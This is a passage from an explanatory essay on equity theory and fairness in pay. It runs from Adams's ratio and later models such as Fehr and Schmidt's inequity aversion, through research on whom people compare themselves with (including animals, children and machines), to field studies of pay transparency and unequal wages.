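But the formula produces absurd results of its own. Someone who contributes 5 and receives 15 gets a value of 2, as does someone who does harm worth 5 and receives 5, or harm worth 10 and receives 10. If 2 is the normal value in a relationship, equity would therefore require a larger reward for the worse offender. Subtracting inputs from outcomes also makes sense only if both are on the same scale. If outcomes are measured in cents instead of dollars, the first two people's values become 299 and 101.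 Adams's ratio avoids this problem because a change of units affects both sides equally.

One reply is to keep Adams's equation but treat all inputs and outcomes as positive. This restriction is reasonable for pay, because a worker who does more harm than good seldom keeps the job. The dispute shows that the theory never had a formula that works in every case, but its main idea doesn't depend on one, since a packer can think she gets too little for her work without calculating a ratio.

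### Other rules, and how decisions come about

A more basic objection is that people do not always want rewards to be proportional to contributions. The social psychologist Morton Deutsch argued in 1975 that proportionality is one rule of distributive justice among several, and that it suits groups that mainly want to be productive. He expected people to prefer equal shares when they care most about getting on with one another, and to give according to need when they care most about each person's welfare and development. Friends who split a restaurant bill evenly and parents who spend more on a sick child are following these other rules, not misapplying Adams's equation.

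Defenders of equity theory can answer that need and membership are also inputs, which Adams's definition allows. The Japanese factories that paid men partly by the size of their families then fit the theory, with children as an input. But the theory then predicts little, because any distribution is proportional to some input. It seems better to say that the factories combined several rules for setting pay.

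Gerald Leventhal, also a psychologist, tried to describe such combinations in a 1980 chapter titled *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* In Leventhal's model, people work out what somebody deserves under each rule and then take a weighted sum:

Deserved outcome = (weight × share by contribution) + (weight × share by need) + (weight × share by equality) + (weight × share by any other rule)

Suppose Ruth and Daniel divide a bonus of $200. Ruth packed 60% of the parcels, so by contribution she deserves $120. Equality gives her $100. Daniel has small children to support, and by need she might deserve only $60. If she gives contribution a weight of 0.5, equality 0.3 and need 0.2, she arrives at

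(0.5 × $120) + (0.3 × $100) + (0.2 × $60) = $102

Ruth may therefore think an even split is almost exactly fair, although she packed 50% more than Daniel. The model can explain this, but if the weights are chosen freely, it can explain almost any other answer too. Deutsch's proposal is easier to test because it predicts which rule will matter most in each kind of group.

Leventhal also objected that equity theory covers only what people receive and leaves out how the decision was made. According to *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996), Leventhal, Jurgis Karuza and William Fry argued that people think a procedure fair when those in charge apply it consistently and without self-interest. They added that it should use accurate information, allow mistakes to be corrected, take account of the people it affects and meet ordinary ethical standards. SIOP's *Justice Lecture Notes*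 (2024), teaching material from a society of work psychologists, gives the example of a woman hiring for a temp agency who fails to be consistent or free of self-interest when she gives the job to a relative over a better-qualified applicant.

A survey of employees at 18 fast-food restaurants with a theft problem gives a reason to treat fair procedures as separate from fair outcomes, though a defender of Adams could count fair procedure as one more outcome, since people value being heard and treated with respect. *Correlates of Employee Theft* reports that judgements of procedural justice helped to explain how much theft employees saw around them, while judgements of distributive justice did not. Employees' views on how wrong stealing is also mattered. A survey cannot show what caused what, and staff may think a restaurant is badly run because its managers ignore theft. Still, the result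 fits Greenberg's study of two plants, where workers took the same pay cut but were given different explanations.

### What would have happened otherwise

The psychologist Robert Folger's "referent cognitions" theory, published in 1986, combined outcomes and procedures in a different way. In this theory, people compare what they got with what they can imagine getting under another procedure. They feel most resentful when they can easily imagine a better result, the procedure that prevented it seems unjustified, and they have little hope that anyone will make up for it later.

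Suppose the warehouse has always given a bonus to anyone who packs 500 parcels a week. One Friday it announces that it will also deduct points for scanning errors, starting with the week just ended. Ruth packed 520 parcels and loses her bonus. She can feel cheated without knowing what Daniel got, because she knows what she would have got under the old rule. If the company shows that scanning errors were sending medicines to the wrong addresses, she may still be disappointed, but she has less reason to be resentful. If she would have missed the bonus under either rule, she has little reason to regret the change.

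Folger and colleagues tested this in the laboratory by changing procedures in ways that left participants worse off. According to Greenberg, the participants' discontent fell only when they received an adequate explanation of why the change was necessary. The theory also suggests that the long meeting at the parts manufacturer worked because it gave workers something worse than the pay cut to compare it with, which was layoffs.

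This changes Adams's theory. He allowed people to compare themselves with their own past, but here the referent is a version of events that never took place. The change also makes prediction harder, because people can imagine any number of alternatives. Ruth could compare her week with the one she would have had under the old rule, under a rule nobody has ever proposed, or if the scanner hadn't jammed. Folger's conditions help predict when a comparison will hurt, but they are much less help in predicting which one will come to mind.

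### Who minds, and how much

Adams wrote as if everyone disliked inequity in roughly the same way. In 1987 Richard Huseman, John Hatfield and Edward Miles proposed that people differ in "equity sensitivity" and sorted them into three types. Equity sensitives behave as Adams described and are most comfortable when the ratios match. Benevolents are content to give more than they get. Entitleds are happiest when they come out ahead and feel little guilt about it. We would therefore expect a weak overpayment effect in a firm that employs many entitleds.

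The evidence only partly supports these types. In a 1985 field study by Huseman and colleagues, equity sensitives were, as expected, most satisfied with their jobs when their rewards were equitable, and entitleds preferred getting too much. But benevolents were also most satisfied when they got too much, and they were more satisfied than entitleds whatever they received. The study did not control the size of the inputs and outcomes, so the groups may not have been reacting to the same situation. Even so, the result suggests that benevolents may simply be easily pleased.

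Reactions to overpayment also seem to differ between countries. Newcastle University's review describes a study in which Dutch car dealers reacted badly to getting either too little or too much, while American dealers minded only getting too little. In another study, Japanese workers regarded overpayment as unfair but Chinese and South Korean workers did not, although all three countries are often described as collectivist. These differences are a reason not to generalize from Adams's students, and not to dismiss overpayment because it doesn't bother Americans much.

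### The economists' version

Economists came to the subject from a different puzzle. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can accept or refuse, but if she refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish person would accept a single cent, yet people often refuse low offers. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained this with a utility function, a formula for how good a result is for somebody. For two people it is

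U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

Here x is a person's own payoff and y is the other person's. The first "max" term is how far she is behind, and is zero if she is ahead. The second is how far she is ahead. Alpha (α) measures how much she minds being behind (disadvantageous inequality), and beta (β) measures how much she minds being ahead (advantageous inequality). Fehr and Schmidt assumed that alpha is at least as large as beta, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, and that beta lies between 0 and 1. If beta were above 1, people would throw away their own money just to reduce their lead.

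Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates of these two numbers from 40 articles. Their averages are 0.467 for alpha and 0.331 for beta. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both have these values, and that Ruth's bonus is $60 and Daniel's is $100:

Ruth: 60 − (0.467 × 40) ≈ 41.3

Daniel: 100 − (0.331 × 40) ≈ 86.8

Ruth's $60 is worth about as much to her as $41 would be if Daniel also got $41. She would therefore rather they each got $42, even though she would get $18 less. In an ultimatum game over $10, someone with Ruth's alpha would refuse an offer of $2 but accept $3.

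With more than two people, the formula averages the gaps over everyone else in the group. If a third packer gets $40, Ruth is $40 behind one colleague and $20 ahead of another, and her utility rises to about 47.3, although her own bonus hasn't changed. The result therefore depends on who is in the group, which can't be determined from the formula. In a laboratory, the group is usually just the other players.

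The estimates behind these averages also vary widely. The true mean of alpha probably lies between 0.30 and 0.64, and that of beta between 0.27 and 0.40. Fehr and Schmidt's original assumptions imply a mean alpha of 0.85, nearly twice the pooled estimate, and a mean beta of 0.315, close to the pooled estimate. About 40% of the alpha estimates are zero or negative, and in most studies that measured both, alpha was no larger than beta. When Nunnari and Pozzi adjusted for the possibility that journals favour certain results, alpha fell to 0.340 and beta rose to 0.400, making beta the larger of the two. The economists' data therefore give little support to the assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead, although the field evidence on pay strongly supports it.

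One reason may be that alpha measures different things in different experiments. Its unweighted average was 0.63 in games where the players respond to each other, but 0.12 when people chose between ways of dividing money. The median in the second group was slightly negative, so in many of these estimates people, if anything, liked the other person having more. Someone who refuses a low offer may dislike being behind, but she may also want to punish the person who made it. Nunnari and Pozzi think that alpha captures both motives in games where the players respond to each other.

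Fehr and Schmidt's formula departs most from Adams's theory by leaving out inputs, such as how much work each person did. Economists call the model "inequity aversion", but it describes an aversion to inequality. If Ruth packed 60 parcels and Daniel packed 100, bonuses of $60 and $100 would be equitable in Adams's sense, but the formula would still lower the value of Ruth's bonus to her by almost $19. If they got $80 each, the formula would count no loss for either of them, although Daniel would have a grievance under Adams's theory.

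Fehr and Schmidt left inputs out because players in a laboratory usually enter as strangers on equal terms and get their roles by chance, so an equal split is a natural standard. It is not a natural standard in a workplace, where people arrive with different skills and do different amounts of work. Newer research has brought some of these inputs back. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, review evidence that merit, luck and concern for equal opportunity all affect how people want money distributed. Ruth may accept a $40 gap if Daniel packed more parcels, but resent it if a program drew his bonus at random or if he got all the aisles with the light boxes.

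## Whom do people compare themselves with, and why those people?

Ruth can resent a $40 gap only if she compares herself with Daniel, and neither Adams's ratio nor the economists' formula predicts whether she will make that comparison. Adams assumed that people mostly compare themselves with co-workers, but when researchers began to ask employees, their answers did not always fit that assumption.

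### What employees say

Martin Patchen, who had linked absence from work to feelings about pay, published a study of wage comparisons among oil refinery workers in 1961. Patchen supposed that a worker weighs two ratios against each other:

my pay / his pay, compared with my position / his position

"Position" means where each man stands on things that ought to affect pay, such as skill, education and seniority. Unequal ratios make a worker dissatisfied, but Patchen, as Adams reports, saw a reason why he might still choose comparisons that produce them. An unfavourable comparison lets him think that he deserves better pay or a higher job, while an even one is comfortable but gives him no grounds for wanting to rise. An ambitious worker may therefore keep comparing himself with someone even though the comparison makes him unhappy, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which people try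 to get rid of inequity.

People also use more than one referent at a time, according to Paul Goodman's *An examination of referents used in the evaluation of pay* (1974), which sorts referents into three classes. "Other" covers other people, in the same firm or elsewhere. "System" covers the employer's own standards, such as a pay scale or a promised raise. "Self" covers a person's own pay at another time or their own idea of what they should earn. All three were related to people's satisfaction with their pay. Ruth might find her wage generous beside Daniel's, low by the company's pay scale and about right beside what she earned last year, so her sense of inequity may differ with each comparison.

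The choice of referent may also affect what people do about a grievance. Scholl, Cooper and McKenna (1987) compared seven referents in *Referent Selection in Determining Equity Perceptions* and found that, depending on the referent, inequity was related differently to satisfaction with pay, plans to stay with the company and how often people did more than their job required.

In 1992 the management researchers Carol Kulik and Maureen Ambrose reviewed this work and proposed that people choose a referent based on how much they know about that person and how relevant they think the comparison is. Both vary with the person and the situation. A woman in a department full of women will know most about women's pay, and an engineer may find engineers at other firms more relevant than sales staff at her own. This may also explain Adams's example of the woman who earns less than a man and does not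 feel unjustly treated. If she compares herself only with other women, she does not consider the gap, whether or not she believes that men deserve more.

Personality seems to matter less. Young and Brymer (2000), in *The Role of Individual Differences in the Referent Selection Process*, surveyed 231 hospitality workers. Those with a strong need for achievement or power were the most likely to compare their pay with their own past or hoped-for pay. The type of referent predicted how fair people thought their pay was, though the association was only 9%. The needs for achievement and power did not reliably predict it. The people who thought their pay fairest tended to say they compared it with nothing. Young and Brymer suggest studying whether employers could "shape or curb" comparisons, but their survey gives no reason to expect this would make anyone happier, since people who are already content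 with their pay have little reason to compare it.

The comparisons people make appear to be fairly stable. In *The role of relevant others in the determination of fair pay*, a doctoral dissertation at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, 206 people reported how often they made each of 18 pay comparisons, how important it was and how satisfied it left them. Three months later, only 5 of these 54 measures had changed significantly, and two or three would be expected to do so by chance. That fits Adams's rule that people resist changing a referent once they have settled on one, though the study gave them no particular reason to change.

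### Oneself, and everybody at once

Adams allowed that people might compare themselves with their own past or, as Patchen had suggested, with themselves in a job they hope to get. Young and Brymer cite a 1986 study by Greg Oldham and colleagues in which employees who compared themselves with their future selves were less satisfied, performed worse, and were absent and left more often. An earlier study by Oldham's group had found high performance among people who used themselves as the point of comparison. A hoped-for job might spur some people on and discourage others, or people who already dislike their jobs might spend more time imagining better ones.

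At the other extreme, the referent can be a whole trade or labour market. Adams gives the example of a factory's only punch-press operator, who compares his pay with what he believes operators earn elsewhere in the region. People who compare themselves with many others must combine those comparisons somehow, and the simplest way is to use the average. *Rank Dependence in Employees’ Wellbeing*, which analyses an experiment and a survey of 16,000 employees, gives evidence that people also care about their rank in the group.

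Suppose a packer earns $600 a week in one of these two teams:

| | Weekly pay of the five packers | Average | Her rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | $300, **$600**, $650, $650, $800 | $600 | 4th |
| Team B | $500, $520, $580, **$600**, $800 | $600 | 2nd |

She would be equally satisfied in both teams if only the average mattered, but happier in Team B if rank matters. She is also better off in Team B under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which uses the size of the gaps rather than her rank. Three colleagues are ahead of her by a total of $300 in Team A, while one is ahead by $200 in Team B.

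### Four explanations

Ruth may pick Daniel because he is similar to her, an explanation that goes back to Festinger. If two packers have the same skill and work equally hard, a difference in their pay must come from something else, such as how the firm treats them. Comparing herself with a surgeon would tell Ruth much less, because too many other things differ. If this explanation is right, people should prefer referents whose inputs are closer to their own, wherever those referents work.

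Ruth may compare herself with Daniel simply because he told her at lunch what he earns. People can only compare themselves with those whose outcomes they can see or guess. If availability explains their choice, they will change referents when their information changes, even if nobody's work or employer has changed. They will also choose a poor match whose outcomes they know over a better match whose outcomes they don't know.

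A third possibility is that Ruth cares about who sets the pay. Adams's 1965 definition of Other suggests this. Under it, two people who are not dealing with each other are comparable if both deal with the same third party, such as an employer, or with employers that Person regards as comparable. Homans also thought that each worker expects the employer to keep his rewards in proportion to those of the other workers. If the same manager or pay rule sets Daniel's wage, Ruth can learn from it how that manager or rule treats people. She can learn from the wage of an identical packer across town what she could earn by leaving, but that wage is no evidence that her own manager is unfair. If this explanation is right, people should compare themselves with anyone under the same allocator, including people who do quite different work.

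The psychologists Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a different reason for caring about a shared authority. From 1988 onwards, they argued that people want to know whether their groups respect them, and judge this by whether the group's authorities seem neutral, mean well and treat them with dignity. On this relational account, Ruth minds getting a worse deal than Daniel because it suggests that she counts for less in the warehouse. Even a trivial difference could therefore hurt her a lot, though she might hardly mind a large one from a group she didn't care about. Comparisons should matter most between fellow members, especially to those who identify strongly with the group.

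The four explanations disagree about some of the people Ruth might compare herself with:

| Possible referent | Similarity | Availability | Shared allocator | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer at another firm, pay known | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Packer in the next aisle, pay secret | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agency packer in the next aisle, known pay set by the agency | Yes | Yes | No | Only if Ruth sees him as one of the team |
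| Warehouse electrician, pay known | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stranger with similar finances who gets a cheaper loan from Ruth's bank, terms known | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Kulik and Ambrose's model covers all of these cases, but it groups similarity, a shared allocator and standing under "relevance". The four explanations may also be compatible. Ruth could compare herself with Daniel when deciding whether to complain and with the packer across town when deciding whether to resign, which would fit Scholl and colleagues' finding that different inequities go with different reactions.

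### Evidence that separates them

People usually resemble their co-workers, can see them, share a boss with them and belong to the same group. The finding that people compare themselves with co-workers therefore supports all four explanations equally. Only unusual cases, where some of these conditions hold and others don't, can help distinguish between the explanations.

Similarity alone does not seem to explain whom people compare themselves with. Paul Sweeney and Dean McFarlin, whose research The Psychologist summarises, expected satisfaction with pay to depend on comparisons with people in the same job. They found that it also depended on what employees thought people in different jobs earned, both in their own company and elsewhere. The results for other companies also conflict with a strict version of the shared-allocator account. Sweeney and McFarlin said that "similarity is in the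 eyes of the beholder", because a mobile employee may identify more with counterparts at a competitor than with nearby colleagues. They may well be right, but if anyone can count as similar, the similarity account no longer predicts much.

The labour researcher Leonard Sayles noticed in the 1950s that foundry workers pressed their demands aggressively when the foundry was part of a larger factory, but were fairly passive in plants that were only foundries. Foundry workers earned good money for hot, heavy work, and Adams explains that workers in other trades looked down on them while resenting their pay. The presence of these other workers apparently mattered, which it should not have if people compared themselves only with others in similar jobs. The other workers were visible, had the same employer and treated the foundry workers as inferiors, so availability, a shared allocator and standing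 could all help explain the comparison.

The black soldiers Stouffer studied in the South are a better test of the shared-allocator explanation, because he thought they compared themselves with black civilians, who were not in the army. If he was right, the soldiers looked to people who were nearby and similar in one important respect, even though different institutions governed their lives. But Stouffer only inferred this comparison. The Virginia dissertation gives some more direct support for availability, since how much people socialised was related to how they viewed the various comparisons. Their ambitions and their wish to move to another employer were also related to these views, as Patchen would have expected, but ambition has little place in any of the four explanations.

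The best evidence on standing comes from studies of procedures. In 1990 Lind, Kanfer and Earley had students work towards a target that an experimenter set. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. This last difference is hard to explain by what the students hoped to gain. Later studies by Tyler and colleagues found that respectful treatment was more closely tied to people's sense of their own worth when the authority came from their own group. These experiments show that people care about more than their results, but the students in 1990 had no better-treated colleague to compare themselves with. The evidence therefore supports Tyler and Lind's account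 of why treatment matters more strongly than it supports any claim about whom people choose as a referent.

Researchers can also separate the explanations by replacing the human allocator with a machine. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an ultimatum game, run by Alan Sanfey and colleagues, in which people received offers from either a human partner or a computer. People refused unfair offers from humans more often, but they also refused many from the computer, even though no other person stood to gain from those offers. However, the proposer in an ultimatum game both divides the money and keeps the rest, so replacing the proposer with a computer removes both the human allocator and the referent. Researchers who study animals have separated the two while debating whether animals compare themselves with others at all.

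### Grapes and cucumbers

The argument began with *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), in which Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal tested five female capuchin monkeys. Each monkey could hand a small stone back to an experimenter in return for food. When a monkey and her partner both got cucumber, she nearly always made the exchange. When the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the monkey offered cucumber more often kept the stone or refused the food, sometimes throwing it out of the chamber. Monkeys refused most often when the partner got the grape for doing nothing, as equity theory would predict.

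The weak point was a control test in which the experimenter put the grape in the empty place where the partner usually sat. The monkeys also refused more often in this test, although no other monkey was getting a better deal. Perhaps they were disappointed to get cucumber when they could see grapes. Brosnan and de Waal pointed out that these refusals became rarer over a session, whereas refusals with a partner present became more common. But with only five monkeys, no result could have reached the usual level of statistical significance in their test of this change.

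Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, collected the original data from 23 such studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In trials where better food was visible, whether or not a partner got it, the odds of a refusal were about 1.7 times as high as in other trials. The crucial test compared only trials with better food visible, and whether a partner was getting the better deal made essentially no difference to refusals.

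That is strong evidence against a general dislike of inequity in this kind of experiment, though it leaves some room for a modest one. The margin of error on the crucial test runs from odds about a third lower to about 40% higher. For capuchins alone, with three studies and 30 monkeys, the best estimate is odds 1.4 times as high, and the true figure could be as much as 2.3, so Brosnan and de Waal may still be right about capuchins. The analysis also leaves out dogs, because researchers usually test them by counting how many commands a dog obeys before it stops. The review *Inequity aversion in dogs* raises a more basic objection to comparing these tasks with human games. Someone who refuses an offer in an ultimatum game also takes away the other player's money, which closes the gap between them, whereas a monkey who throws away her cucumber widens the gap because her partner keeps the grape.

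Other experiments vary separately whether a human or a machine hands out the food and whether a partner is there to get the better share. They test whether animals refuse food because they compare themselves with the partner or because they are disappointed in a human who could have given them something better. Jan Engelmann and colleagues found that chimpanzees refused more often when a human handed out the food, whether or not a partner was present. *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* reports that 12 macaques also refused food more often from a human than from a machine. These animals seem to react to how somebody treats them, and may do so without comparing themselves with a referent.

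By contrast, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, found that bonobos refused most often when a machine dispensed the food and a partner got the better share, which disappointment with a human cannot explain. The partner made no such difference when a human handed out the food. That is odd, because in the team's other experiment bonobos did refuse more when a human gave a partner better food. Only six bonobos took part in the comparison of humans with machines, three with each. The result is weak evidence that apes share the human sense of fairness, though it is a good reason to test more bonobos.

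### Children in seven societies

The evidence on children is much stronger. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. Two children sat facing each other, and one decided whether to accept or reject a division of sweets or similar treats. If the decider rejected it, neither child got anything. Some deciders were offered one treat while the other child would get four, and others were offered four while the other child would get one. All deciders were also offered equal divisions, so the experimenters could tell a dislike of inequality from a general habit of saying no.

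In all seven societies, children came to reject getting less than the other child, by the age of 4 to 6 in the United States and Canada but only by about 10 in the Mexican village. They came to reject getting more only in the United States, Canada and Uganda, and did so several years later. Blake and colleagues note that the Ugandan schools had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, which might explain the result there.

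Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows how differently the two kinds of refusal should be understood. Rejecting a division leaves both children with nothing, which has a value of zero, so a child should reject whenever the division is worth less than that to her:

One for me, four for you: 1 − (α × 3) is below zero if α is more than about 0.33

Four for me, one for you: 4 − (β × 3) is below zero if β is more than about 1.33

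The average alpha in Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis, 0.467, is high enough to explain the first refusal. The second would require a beta above 1, the upper limit Fehr and Schmidt assumed, yet some older children do refuse in that case. They may be following a rule about sharing or protecting their reputation in front of the child watching them, two explanations that Blake and colleagues consider.

Children who refuse to get less than another child may be showing an early sense of fairness that covers only unfairness to themselves, or they may just not want a rival to get ahead. If rivalry is the reason, children should start refusing at a younger age where they compete more. Blake and colleagues suggest that the Mexican children, many of whom knew each other from a small community, may have competed less. Rivalry differs from standing in Tyler and Lind's sense, because no authority's opinion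 of the child is at stake.

Disliking getting less than a peer seems to develop very widely, while disliking getting more depends much more on where a person grows up. Neither aversion is entirely fixed, even in adulthood. *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* reports that people can acquire both by learning what someone else prefers. The children's game cannot show whom children would choose to compare themselves with, because the experimenters seated a peer opposite them.

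### Can a machine be a referent?

Suppose the warehouse brings in a packing robot. In Adams's terms, it is a strange referent because it has something like inputs, since it packs parcels, but no outcomes, since it gets no wage. Ruth therefore cannot judge whether it is overpaid. She could still compare her own work with the robot's, and if it packs 900 parcels while she packs 500, she may rate her own contribution lower than before.

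The closest evidence on whether people compare themselves with machines comes from research on job loss. In 2019 Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni reported a series of studies, most of which used imagined scenarios, about workers replaced by other people, robots or software. People tended to prefer a human replacement when somebody else lost the job, but a machine when they imagined losing their own. Being replaced by a machine threatened their self-worth less, although they thought it worse for their economic future.

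This suggests that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, or that they mind the comparison less. Being replaced by a person implies that someone similar is better at the job, or at least that the employer thinks so. Being replaced by a robot that can lift more is no more insulting than being unable to lift as much as a forklift. Similarity and standing both predict this, because a robot is very unlike a worker and is not a fellow member whom the firm could respect more. The studies do not separate these two explanations. They also measured threat and preference rather than fairness, and someone who finds being replaced by a robot less humiliating may still think it unfair that the firm spends money on robots instead of wages.

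If similarity is the reason, the protection may not last. In 2019 most people could think of a machine as having quite different abilities from their own. That is harder for a translator or programmer whose software now does much of the same work. If standing is the reason, a more capable machine should make little difference unless people start to see it as a colleague. If availability is the reason, even a very unfamiliar machine could become a referent when a screen on the wall shows its parcel count next to Ruth's.

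## What happens when workers learn what their colleagues earn?

In March 2008 the Sacramento Bee, a California newspaper, put the pay of the state's employees into a searchable online database. These salaries had always been public by law, but until then people had to request them in writing. University of California staff could now look up a colleague's pay in seconds. This let economists run an experiment that was not available to Adams, in which people compare their pay with that of colleagues they know.

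Card, Mas and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random subset of employees at three campuses about the database and asked if they had heard of it. Three to ten days later, they surveyed everyone. Just over 20% of the 41,975 people on their initial list responded. The main analysis covers the 6,411 who answered the key questions and whose salaries the researchers could find. Almost half of the people who had received the email had used the site, compared with 19% of those who had not.

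At the Los Angeles campus, the researchers also asked people whose pay they had looked up. Of those who visited the site because of the email, 87% looked up colleagues in their own department and 54% looked up people in other departments on the same campus. Only about a quarter looked up people at other campuses or the university's best-known employees. They chose for themselves whose pay to check, so this is unusually direct support for Adams's assumption that people compare themselves with co-workers. It doesn't show why they do, because all four explanations of how people choose a referent predict it.

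### Being behind and being ahead

Card and colleagues combined three answers into one satisfaction score: how satisfied people were with their pay, how satisfied they were with their job, and whether they thought their wage was fair compared with others' in their department. They then separated people who earned less than their department's median from those who earned more, treating faculty and other staff as different groups.

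Among people paid below the median, the email lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's scores are). It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, a relative increase of about a fifth. People above the median showed no significant change on either measure. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and depended more on people's pay rank than on how many dollars below the median they earned.

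These effects look small partly because most people who got the email either ignored the site or would have used it anyway. The email changed the behaviour of only about 28 people in 100. If the whole effect came from them, the increase among those below the median would be

4.3 / 0.28 ≈ 15 percentage points

The email mentioned "pay inequality", which might have been enough to annoy low earners. To check this, the researchers sent some employees in Los Angeles a similarly worded email about a site that listed only top administrators' salaries. This email had little effect on low earners, so they seem to have been reacting to their colleagues' salaries rather than the wording.

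Faculty may have compared themselves with people across the campus, not just in their department. When Card and colleagues compared pay with the campus median instead of the department median, faculty below it became less satisfied and those above it became more satisfied. Other staff reacted more to their position in their department. The evidence is weak because only about 15% of the sample were faculty, but this is the only case in the study where earning more than colleagues seems to have pleased people.

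People who say they will look for a job often stay. Card and colleagues checked the campus directories again more than two years later and found that slightly more of the lowest-paid people who got the email had left, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive. Dube, Giuliano and Leonard (2018) provide much better evidence on leaving in *Fairness and Frictions*, a study of sales staff at a large American retailer that raised wages when the federal minimum wage went up in 1996 and 1997. The firm grouped staff into bands 15 cents wide and moved everyone in a band to the same new wage. For example, using invented figures, a clerk earning $5.04 an hour might have gone up to $5.20 and one earning $5.05 to $5.30.

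Two clerks whose original wages differed by a cent were probably much alike in other ways, so the new ten-cent gap between them, about 2% of the average wage, was close to random. Dube and colleagues used these gaps to estimate how clerks responded to their own raises and to their peers' raises. They mainly defined peers as people in the same store and job whose original wages were within 30 cents of each other.

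If a clerk's peers earned 1% more while her own wage stayed the same, the estimates imply that she was about 20% more likely to leave within three months. The increase was about 9% over six months and 3% over nine. For a typical clerk, an extra ten cents for her peers shortened her stay by about a month. The effect came from peers who earned more than she did. Clerks who got bigger raises were less likely to leave, but mainly when their peers got different raises. When everyone got a similar raise, its size had no clear effect on leaving.

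These results are hard to explain if people care only about what they can buy with their wages. They also suggest that a raise may not make a clerk more likely to stay if her colleagues get one too. But payroll records show only who left, not what clerks knew about each other's pay or how they felt about it, so Dube and colleagues infer from the pattern of departures that unfairness was the reason.

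In both studies, workers reacted much more to earning less than their colleagues than to earning more. Adams had guessed that people are less sensitive to being overpaid than underpaid, but he still expected overpayment to make them uncomfortable. The University of California employees paid above the median showed no sign of discomfort. They may have felt both guilt and pride, which cancelled out, or they may have known roughly where they stood before they saw the website.

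### When workers can see the reason

The retailer's ten-cent gaps were arbitrary, but employers often have a reason for paying one person more than another. In Adams's theory, a pay difference that matches a difference in inputs is not an inequity. *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2018) reports a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India that tested whether workers see it that way. Their 2016 working paper with the same title describes the design in more detail.

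The researchers employed 378 men in teams of three. Each team made one product, such as rope, brooms or incense sticks, but every man worked alone and earned a flat daily wage. After two weeks of training at about 250 rupees a day, everyone got a raise. The researchers decided at random whether a team's members would all get the same wage or three different wages, in order of how much each had produced during training. With a training wage of 250 rupees, the possible new wages were:

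| Output during training | Unequal team | Equal team, low wage | Equal team, medium wage | Equal team, high wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 260 | 260 | 270 | 280 |
| Middle | 270 | 260 | 270 | 280 |
| Highest | 280 | 260 | 270 | 280 |

The least productive man in an unequal team earned the same 260 rupees as the least productive man in an equal team on the low wage; only their teammates' wages differed. Managers told each man his wage in private, but by the end of the month 74% of the men in unequal teams knew what both teammates earned. Hardly anyone knew the wages in other teams. Output and attendance fell only after the first payday with the new wages, and supervisors had noticed that men tended to discuss their pay on paydays.

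How the men reacted to unequal pay depended on whether they could see who produced more. This was easier with products that piled up beside the person making them. The 2018 paper reports that when workers could not easily observe their colleagues' productivity, unequal pay reduced output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. When they could clearly see that better-paid colleagues produced more, unequal pay had no discernible effect on output, attendance or how well the team got on.

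The working paper gives smaller figures in its summary because they cover everyone in the unequal teams, including men who could see why their teammates earned more. Its detailed results contain all of these estimates:

| Men on unequal pay | Change in output | Change in attendance |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.24 standard deviations | −11.7 points |
| Lowest-paid man in each team | −0.33 standard deviations | −12.0 points |
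| Men with no visible reason for the difference | −0.445 standard deviations | −18.1 points |

The last row, which matches the published figures, covers men whose output was hard to compare and whose next-best teammate had not produced much more than they had during training. The other men had at least one visible reason for the pay difference, either output that was easier to compare or a teammate who had produced much more. For them, the estimated effect on output was almost exactly zero. Their estimated attendance was still about 5 points lower, although this was not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Visible reasons clearly helped, but they may not have removed all of the discomfort.

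The Indian workers' behavior is the best evidence so far that people react to inequity and not just to earning less than others. Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no term for inputs, so it predicts that a man who earns 20 rupees less than his teammate will mind just as much whether or not he can see that the teammate has made more brooms. The workers minded less when they could see it. Adams's theory fits better, as long as it counts only the inputs people can see.

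Workers here also saw the pay rule as unfair when they could not check it. The researchers ranked men by output in the same way whatever they made, so the rule was no less accurate for products whose output was hard to compare. Before the raises, managers had even told each man privately how his output ranked in his team, but that was apparently not enough to make the pay differences acceptable.

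The differences in output also had to be surprisingly large. Suppose one man makes 100 brooms a day for 260 rupees, and his teammate makes 110 for 270:

260 / 100 = 2.60 rupees per broom

270 / 110 ≈ 2.45 rupees per broom

Breza and colleagues found that a better-paid teammate had to produce about 20% more before the harm from unequal pay clearly shrank, although neighbouring wages differed by less than 5%. If output were the only input, Adams's ratio would make the lower-paid man in such a pair slightly overpaid. Workers may not have noticed smaller differences in output, or they may have overrated their own work. Either explanation fits Adams's claim that people judge by inputs as they see them, but both make his ratio hard to use for setting wages. Even if an employer pays exactly in proportion to output, people who produce a bit less may still think their pay is unfair.

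Attendance fell among the best-paid men in unequal teams too, by about 10 percentage points. These men were less likely than comparable men in equal teams to call their wages unfair, so guilt about being overpaid is a poor explanation. They were also less happy, and Breza and colleagues suggest that they found it unpleasant to work and eat lunch beside resentful teammates.

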